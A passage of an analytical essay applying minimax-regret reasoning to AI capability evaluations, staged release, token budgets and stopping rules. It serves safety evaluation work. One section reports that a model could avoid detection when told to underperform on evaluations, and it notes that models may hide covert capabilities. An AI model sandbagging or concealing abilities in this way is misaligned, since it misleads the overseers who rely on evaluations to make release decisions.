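The breakdown point is about 20 points for a model that averages 30%, and about 40 for one that averages 10%. The evaluators can report that number without defending any particular value of g. Whoever decides on release then only has to judge whether outsiders could plausibly raise the success rate by that much. This may be fairly easy to judge at 40 points and very hard at 8.

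## What changes when staged release and other options are available?

So far the evaluators could only release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or choose between the two by lottery. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also give access to only some users. Suppose benefits and harms both grow in proportion to f, the share of users with access. The value of f that minimizes maximum regret is then B/(L + B), the same as the chance of release in the lottery, or about 1% of users.

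The regret is again about 990 whether the model is safe or dangerous, but it is now certain, whereas the lottery carried a small chance of losing the full 100,000.

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, compares this kind of splitting to an investor's mix of stocks and bonds. He imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments, only one of which works, but nobody knows which one. A patient can't divide the risk, but a health agency that gives each treatment to half the population ensures that half survive. An agency using minimax regret would split the population this way, while a Bayesian would give everyone the treatment more likely to work. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either choice.

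### A share that changes with the evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or rejects a new drug, often after trials too short to measure what patients care about. A trial of a heart drug may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, proposes longer trials and, while they run, temporary licenses to sell a limited quantity of the drug. Experts would regularly update the lowest and highest average benefit that the drug could still have, β_L and β_U. If the existing treatment has a known benefit α between the two, the share of patients who get the new drug is

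(β_U − α)/(β_U − β_L).

Manski calls this the adaptive minimax-regret rule. In his hypothetical example, patients on the existing treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nothing is known about the new drug at first, but each year's deaths narrow the range:

| Year | Possible average survival with the new drug (years) | Share who get it | Worst regret (years of life) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
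| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 |

The share dips in the first year even though only 10% of patients on the new drug died, compared with 20% on the existing one. Those deaths lowered the best possible average, and the range was still very wide. Under maximin, nobody would get the drug until year 5, because in year 4 it could still be slightly worse than the existing treatment.

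For a hidden ability, the same rule would keep a model at 1% of users however many attempts failed. Failures never rule out the dangerous state, so the range of possible outcomes doesn't narrow. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, offer a way around this. They multiply the regret under each hypothesis by a weight that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the results so far. A safe model always fails, so its weight stays at 1. The weight of the dangerous state is m, the chance that a dangerous model would have failed every attempt so far. The share becomes

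f = B/(B + mL).

Suppose the evaluators spread their 380 attempts over four quarters and would withdraw the model after any success. In each quarter, full release gains 1,000 if the model is safe and loses 100,000 if it is dangerous. As before, a dangerous model shows its ability in 2% of attempts.

| Failed attempts so far | Share of users with access | Expected regret for that quarter, as judged before testing |
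|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 990 |
| 95 | 6% | 937 |
| 190 | 31% | 691 |
| 285 | 75% | 251 |
| 380 | 95% | 48 |

This release schedule isn't the best one. Manski warns that a rule that minimizes worst-case regret for each group in turn may not do so for all the groups together. Over the first four quarters, leaving out the cost of the attempts, the schedule has a worst-case regret of about 2,870. The evaluators could lower that to about 2,180 by releasing to nobody for two quarters, to 82% of users in the third and to everyone in the fourth. Early access isn't worth the risk here because the evaluators know least at the start, and the early users don't help them learn more.

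In Manski's drug example, the early patients provide the evidence. A limited release can provide similar evidence about a model if its users probe it or the developer monitors them for misuse. But a small group of well-behaved customers may never try the harmful task, and a quarter without incidents would then be little evidence about the danger.

### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug given to 1% of patients can directly harm only those patients, but one person with access to a dangerous model may be able to cause the entire loss. Suppose 100 of the potential users are malicious and any one of them would cause the entire loss if given access. A random 1% of users then includes at least one of them about 63% of the time, so the expected regret for a dangerous model is about 63,000 instead of 990. The share of users that minimizes worst-case regret falls to about 1 in 10,000, which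 is hardly different from withholding the model. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) finds that splitting still minimizes maximum regret in many problems where one person's treatment affects others, but the split can be so uneven that it makes little practical difference.

Developers can also select users instead of choosing them at random, and in this example who gets access matters far more than how many do. Suppose a vetted group would provide 20% of the benefit of full release but only 0.1% of the expected harm. Releasing to that group has a regret of 800 if the model is safe and 100 if it is dangerous, so its worst regret is lower than that of withholding the model or releasing it to a random 1% of users. Testing still does better, with a worst regret of 430.

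Manski's proposal also lets the FDA rescind approval. A developer can similarly cut off access to a model on its own servers, though it can't undo an attack that has already happened. The adaptive rule is unsuitable for deciding whether to release a model's weights, because any recipient can copy them, so a release to 1% of users may soon become a release to everyone.

The blog Healthcare Economist objects that a limited release is hard to defend politically, because people will ask why a drug that works is restricted, or why one that may be harmful is sold at all. The public might well react this way, but the regulator doesn't yet know whether the drug works or is harmful. A more serious problem is that the evidence may never settle the question. Manski's rule would then keep the drug partly approved forever, and he accepts that firms and patients might not tolerate this.

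### When partial release becomes the norm

Averaging squared regret usually leads to splitting, even without an elicitation gap. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* gives the example of 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success counts as +1, a failure as −1 and the status quo as zero. Someone who follows the average outcome treats everyone, but would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. Minimizing worst-case squared regret instead means treating 54% of people in the first case and 46% in the second.

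Splitting helps because squaring makes small regrets almost negligible. Suppose a planner moves 1% of people to the treatment that looks worse. If it is worse, average regret rises from zero to 1% of the difference between the treatments, and the square of that is 0.01% of the squared difference. If it is better, squared regret falls by about 2% of the squared difference. The move is worthwhile if the chance that the planner has misjudged the treatments is above about 0.5%.

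For normally distributed estimates, the share who get the new treatment is

e^(2.46z)/(1 + e^(2.46z)),

where z is its estimated advantage in standard errors. Applied to the 262-run test with a 50% danger threshold and equally bad errors, this would release a model that averaged 49% to about 69% of users, and one that averaged 45% to about 98%.

The choice of criterion also affects sample size. A planner who follows the average needs 40% more observations to achieve the same worst-case squared regret as this rule, and one who uses a conventional hypothesis test needs 1,100% more.

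Squared regret also distinguishes staged release from a lottery. For a dangerous model, giving 1% of users access has the same average regret as releasing it to everyone with probability 1%, but the lottery's average squared regret is about 100 times as high. Someone who especially dislikes large losses therefore has a good reason to prefer the staged release, as long as harm scales with the number of users.

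### How an option nobody chooses can change the decision

Staged release is one of many options that a developer might add to the list, and under minimax regret the list itself affects the decision. Suppose a government offers an agreement that the developer must accept before any testing. The agreement is worth 800 to the developer if the model is dangerous, because the government will pay for research into the danger. It costs the developer 700 if the model is safe. (These figures are again an illustration.)

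| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Largest regret without the offer | Largest regret with the offer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Withhold untested | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Make 380 attempts | 620 | −430 | 430 | 1,230 |
| Release untested | 1,000 | −100,000 | 100,000 | 100,800 |
| Accept the agreement | −700 | 800 | not available | 1,700 |

The offer makes the evaluators switch from testing the model to withholding it untested, even though they turn the offer down. It raises the best possible payoff when the model is dangerous from 0 to 800, which adds 800 to the regret of every other option in that state. The dangerous state therefore matters more when comparing testing with withholding, and withholding is better in that state.

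If the evaluators can use a lottery, they make the 380 attempts with probability two-thirds and otherwise accept the agreement, so the offer is no longer an option that nobody chooses. But the problem returns if the agreement costs 5,000 when the model is safe. The best lottery then never accepts the agreement, yet adding the offer lowers the chance of testing from about 92% to about 18%.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. If testing is better than withholding, an offer that the evaluators will refuse seems to be no reason to change their minds, because it gives them no new information about the model and doesn't change the payoff of either plan. This principle is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Expected loss satisfies it, because the extra regret is the same for every existing option and cancels out when the evaluators compare averages.

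One reply is that rejecting minimax regret on these grounds leads to something worse. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied decision rules through axioms, meaning basic requirements that a reasonable rule might have to meet. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate and extend the results. They start with requirements that maximin and minimax regret share. For example, an option that is better in every state must rank higher, the labels on the states must not matter, and listing the same state twice must change nothing. They then compare two ways of completing the list:

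- **Full independence of irrelevant alternatives.** With one further technical condition, only maximin satisfies all the axioms.
- **A weaker independence.** Adding an option must not affect the ranking of the others unless the new option is the unique best in some state. If the ranking must also stay the same when every option is mixed with the same unavoidable risk, only minimax regret remains.

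The agreement is the unique best option if the model is dangerous, so the weaker condition allows it to change the decision. Maximin avoids this problem but fails the requirement about unavoidable risk, which is why its recommendation changed earlier when both payoffs for a safe model fell by 1,000.

This is a good reply to someone who would otherwise use maximin. It is less convincing to a Bayesian, who would reject the requirement that labels not matter. If the evaluators have evidence that danger is rare, "safe" and "dangerous" aren't interchangeable labels. Treating all states as equally likely doesn't satisfy every axiom either, because splitting the dangerous state into two with identical payoffs would raise the probability of danger from one half to two-thirds.

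Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats failures of independence as a sign of ambiguity, meaning that the decision-maker has no single probability for each state. This explains when the list of options affects the choice, but it doesn't show that the list should affect it. Halpern and Leung's weights reduce the problem as data accumulate, since their rule approaches expected utility when the results increasingly favor one hypothesis. The weights don't help before the first attempt, when every hypothesis has full weight and the evaluators have to decide whether to test. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, proposes an iterated version of minimax regret. Only in problems that meet certain conditions, it satisfies eight desirable properties, and none of the common criteria satisfies all eight.

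### Fixing the list of options

Evaluators can limit the problem by writing down the options before testing and publishing them with the stopping rule. The list should include all the options open to the developer and no others. Otherwise, someone who wants to block a release could add an attractive but unrealistic option, and someone who wants to ship the model could leave out a real one. If a real option appears later, the evaluators should calculate the choice with and without it and report both results.

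Evaluators don't need to check every possible addition. An option that isn't the unique best in any state can change the decision only if the evaluators choose it. The staged releases in these examples are of this kind, since full release is better if the model is safe and withholding is better if it is dangerous. Early access for network defenders could be different. If defenders could use a dangerous model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them, early access might be the best option in the dangerous state, and adding it could change the choice between testing and withholding.

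The evaluators could also hold the benchmark constant instead of the list. If they always measure regret against 1,000 for a safe model and 0 for a dangerous one, the agreement no longer affects how testing compares with withholding, and they test. But they then have to justify measuring against 0 when an available option yields 800.

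## Can the rule be applied to the evaluations that are run today?

As of December 2026, no published work appears to use minimax regret to decide how much capability elicitation is enough. Developers and government testers rely on written policies, fixed budgets and, more recently, software that stops a test once its result is precise enough. Some of their measurements could still be used in a regret calculation.

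### What company policies ask for

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists seven companies whose policies cover capability elicitation, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies describe it in general terms. Anthropic once had a rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced this with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, commits the company only to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk.

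The 1% rule had no connection to regret, since the cost of training a model is a poor guide to how hard its abilities are to find. But outsiders could at least have checked whether Anthropic followed it, which they can't do with "significant effort."

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, is more specific about methods. Its evaluations should approximate everything the relevant adversary could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available, and should add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

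In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations." It also warns that others may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than Google puts into assessing risk, so its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research ability, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. Google considers the risk acceptable if the assessment indicates that a model has not reached a capability level of concern, so weak elicitation could lead directly to release.

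These passages all give guidance about the elicitation gap. A team that matches its adversaries has a gap close to zero for those adversaries. But none of the passages gives a budget, a number of attempts or a stopping rule.

OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind about its GPT-6 Astra model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its framework. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached that level. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections.

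OpenAI thus began to act when the danger was only possible, much as minimax regret would recommend, but it had an option between withholding the model and releasing it unchanged. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If safeguards would prevent nearly all the harm, their cost would replace B as the limit on how much testing is worthwhile.

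OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one test that resembles the attempts in the elicitation examples. Adaptive attackers tried to get harmful help from the model over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counted the defense as successful only if every attempt failed to get unsafe help. The success rate is therefore the chance that n attempts all fail, which is what evaluators need to know about a hidden ability. However, the test measures how well the model refuses rather than what it can do.

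OpenAI also reports that Astra could avoid detection when instructed to underperform on evaluations. For models that might underperform unprompted, the framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes the underperformance or a conservative upper bound on the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Ordinary repeated runs would do little to reduce the gap between measured and actual capability in such cases.

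### What a fixed budget misses

Evaluators also have to decide how long each attempt may last. To study this, AISI and the security company Irregular ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let them solve about an additional 8% of AISI's tasks.

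In a later study, AISI raised the token limit step by step on several kinds of tasks. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. Raising it to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, by about 22%. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

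The limit matters most for long tasks. AISI estimated the length of the hacking tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a gap measured on last year's model is probably too small for this year's.

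In the hacking tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at around 660 million tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost $10 on average, so a run with a 660-million-token limit might cost $130. An evaluator who stopped at 50 million would then leave a gap of at least 20 points between the measured success rate and the rate that someone willing to spend $130 per run could reach.

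AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets," which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. This is a sensible test for one scaffold, but the model's performance could start improving again with a different scaffold where it leveled off with the first.

Irregular proposes a different measure, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the token limit is too low for the model to finish, falls as the limit rises, and eventually rises again as failed attempts run longer. AISI suggests looking for the limit where cost per success is lowest.

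That advice agrees with minimax regret when evaluators are looking for a hidden ability with a known chance of success p. Cost per success is c/p, and the worst regret of the best plan, without lotteries, is

(c/p) × (1 + ln(pL/c)).

For a given loss L, the worst regret depends only on the cost per success, c/p, and falls as c/p falls, so the token limit with the lowest c/p also gives the lowest worst regret. But evaluators can calculate c/p only after some attempts have succeeded. Models solved 8% of tasks only above 10 million tokens, and an evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have had no successes on those tasks from which to calculate it.

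### Stopping when the estimate is precise

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free software package that ends parts of an evaluation early. Evaluators often run every task the same number of times, even when some results are clear after a few runs. For each task and each group of tasks, the package tracks a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true performance. Its statistical model uses results from each task to help estimate performance on the others, while allowing tasks to differ in difficulty.

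Sampling stops under either of two rules:

- **Precision:** the interval is narrower than a target that the evaluators set.
- **Stabilization:** the interval has stopped changing noticeably.

If neither applies, the evaluation uses its full planned budget. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the package requires more data before stopping, because a single rare success may be what the evaluators are looking for. The package also records the reason for every stop.

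Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the method on an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten runs of each. Across nine settings, which combined three types of scoring with three levels of performance, the method reached the same overall conclusions with between 60 and 860 runs, or 57% to 97% fewer than the 2,000 planned. The size of this reduction depends on how many runs the evaluators had planned. The tests also used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which are quite unlike a long simulated attack.

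Stopping on precision is a reasonable way to estimate a score. For a release decision, it can stop too late or too early, because it takes no account of the danger threshold or the losses. The next table compares a simplified precision rule, which stops when a 95% interval extends 5 points either side of the estimate, with the minimax-regret stopping boundary for a 50% threshold. K is again the loss from a wrong call per unit of distance from the threshold, and each run costs 1. (The figures are worked examples and assume independent runs.)

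| True success rate | Runs under the precision rule | Average runs under minimax regret, K = 100,000 | Average runs under minimax regret, K = 1,000,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 384 | 256 | about 1,160 |
| 60% | 369 | 80 | 170 |
| 10% | 138 | 20 | 43 |

A model that succeeds 10% of the time is clearly below the threshold after about two dozen runs, but the precision rule requires 138. For a model right at the threshold, the rule requires 384 runs, regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

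The difference is more serious for rare abilities. After 59 straight failures, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%. But if an ability appears 2% of the time, 59 attempts will miss it about three times in ten, for a worst regret of around 30,000 with the usual L of 100,000. The extra caution below 1% is meant for such cases, but how much is enough depends on L, which isn't one of the package's inputs.

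Neither rule, as it stands, accounts for the elicitation gap. An estimate can be very precise and still describe only what the model does with 2 million tokens. But if evaluators know an upper limit, g, on the gap, a precision rule becomes a good choice. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, extra runs stop reducing worst-case regret once the standard error falls to about 0.4g. When g is 10 points, that means a 95% interval extending about 8 points either side. Evaluators could use optstop with that target and add half of g to the result before comparing it with the threshold.

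### Which inputs anyone has measured

The cost of a run, c, is the best-known quantity. AISI's average is $10. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 for easier tasks and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. These are costs per run, and a new scaffold or a round of fine-tuning also takes staff time, which may well be the larger expense.

Evaluators know much less about p, the chance that one attempt reveals a hidden ability. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate true success rates precisely. Even a precise rate would apply only to the token limit and scaffold used, and to tasks that some model has already solved, while the rule requires the rate for an ability nobody has seen yet.

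The number of outside attempts, M, is mostly guesswork. The competition with more than 60,000 exploits shows how productive outsiders can be, but nobody knows how many people would try something similar after an ordinary release. Anthropic wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs combined. A developer that achieved this would have some evidence that its attempts were worth more than outsiders', at least for safeguards.

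The published figures for the gap, g, are all lower limits. They include the gains from larger token budgets and the differences between scaffolds in Starace's experiments. AISI's budget studies changed how much compute a model could use, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning would add. That could be a large omission for a model with public weights.

There is no published estimate of B, the benefit of release, but developers sometimes hold back despite the losses. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

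These examples suggest that B is often the cost of a delay rather than the full value of a model. If a model would bring in $2.6 billion a year, a two-week delay costs about $100 million, or less if customers buy later. The benefit to users should count too, but it is harder to estimate.

The losses, L and K, are the least measured of all. Anthropic's policy describes one category as weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and Google refers to "severe harm." These descriptions help evaluators decide which abilities to test for, but not how many more attempts are worth making.

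### One evaluation with inputs ten times higher or lower

For Irregular's hard hacking tasks, the published figures are a success rate of roughly 60% for recent models and a cost of up to $20 for most runs. Suppose evaluators want to compare such a model with a danger threshold near 50%, and a wrong call costs $10 million for every percentage point between the true rate and the threshold, so K is $1 billion. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are equally bad. The threshold, K and the gap are invented for this example.

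| Change to the inputs | Best number of runs with no gap | Best number with a 10-point gap | Worst regret with the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16,500 | 157 | $25 million |
| K ten times higher | 76,700 | 157 | $250 million |
| K ten times lower | 3,560 | 156 | $2.5 million |
| Runs cost $200 each | 3,560 | 156 | $25 million |
| Runs cost $2 each | 76,700 | 157 | $25 million |
| Gap of 1 point | — | 9,100 | $2.7 million |
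| Gap of 100 points | — | 0 | $250 million |

The answer depends heavily on K and the cost of a run when there is no gap, but on neither when the gap is 10 points, because the evaluators reach the limit on useful runs long before cost matters. They spend about $3,100 on runs and are left with a worst regret of $25 million. Halving the gap would be worth about $12.5 million. Even if K is ten times too high, better elicitation should get a far larger budget than more repetition.

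The 157 runs have to be independent, and runs of the same task usually aren't. AISI used 78 hacking tasks to compare the effort that people and models need. If two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs of each of 78 tasks are equivalent to about 142 independent runs, and no amount of repetition would bring the total above 156. With enough repetition, a suite of about 78 tasks would therefore be nearly large enough for a gap of 10 points, but it would be too small for a gap of 5.

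For a hidden ability, the result depends most on p, the chance that a dangerous model shows the ability in one attempt. AISI's figure is $10 per run. The example of a two-week delay gives a B of $100 million, and keeping the earlier ratio of 100 between L and B makes L $10 billion. With these values and a p of 2%, the best plan without lotteries is about 840 attempts, which cost $8,400.

| Input changed | Attempts if it is ten times higher | Attempts if it is ten times lower |
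|---|---:|---:|
| Loss L | 956 | 725 |
| Cost per attempt c | 725 | 956 |
| Benefit B | 840 | 840 |
| Chance per attempt p | about 90 | 7,250 |

If two people's estimates of the loss differ by a factor of ten, the numbers of attempts they plan would differ by at most about 120, whereas a similar disagreement about p would change the plan completely.

If evaluators can't put a lower limit on p but harm requires an outsider to find the ability, the test becomes much larger. For example, if outsiders make 3,000 attempts, each as good as an evaluator's, the earlier formula √(LM/(ec)) gives about 1 million attempts at a cost of roughly $10.5 million. Counting the benefits of a model whose ability nobody finds lowers this to about 260,000 attempts. In both versions, if B were $10 million instead of $100 million, the model would be withheld without testing. Whether evaluators assume a value for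 p or for M therefore matters more than any of the tenfold changes in the table.

### Who would set the values

The people who would have to choose B and L currently work for the developers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the company's reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. Google leaves such decisions to its own governance bodies and acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective judgment.

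A developer receives much of the benefit of a release, while other people would bear most of the loss from a catastrophe. The developer therefore has a reason to set B high and L low, even if everyone involved is sincere. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties could also set L and the limit on the gap, while the developer reports its costs and the value of a release.

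The third parties wouldn't need to be very exact about how much worse wrongful release is than the opposite error. With a 10-point gap and a perfect measurement, the margin to add is 5 points if the two errors are equally bad, about 9.1 if wrongful release is ten times worse, and about 9.9 if it is a hundred times worse. They would mainly have to decide whether wrongful release is clearly the worse mistake, since the choice between ten and a hundred times changes the margin by less than a point.
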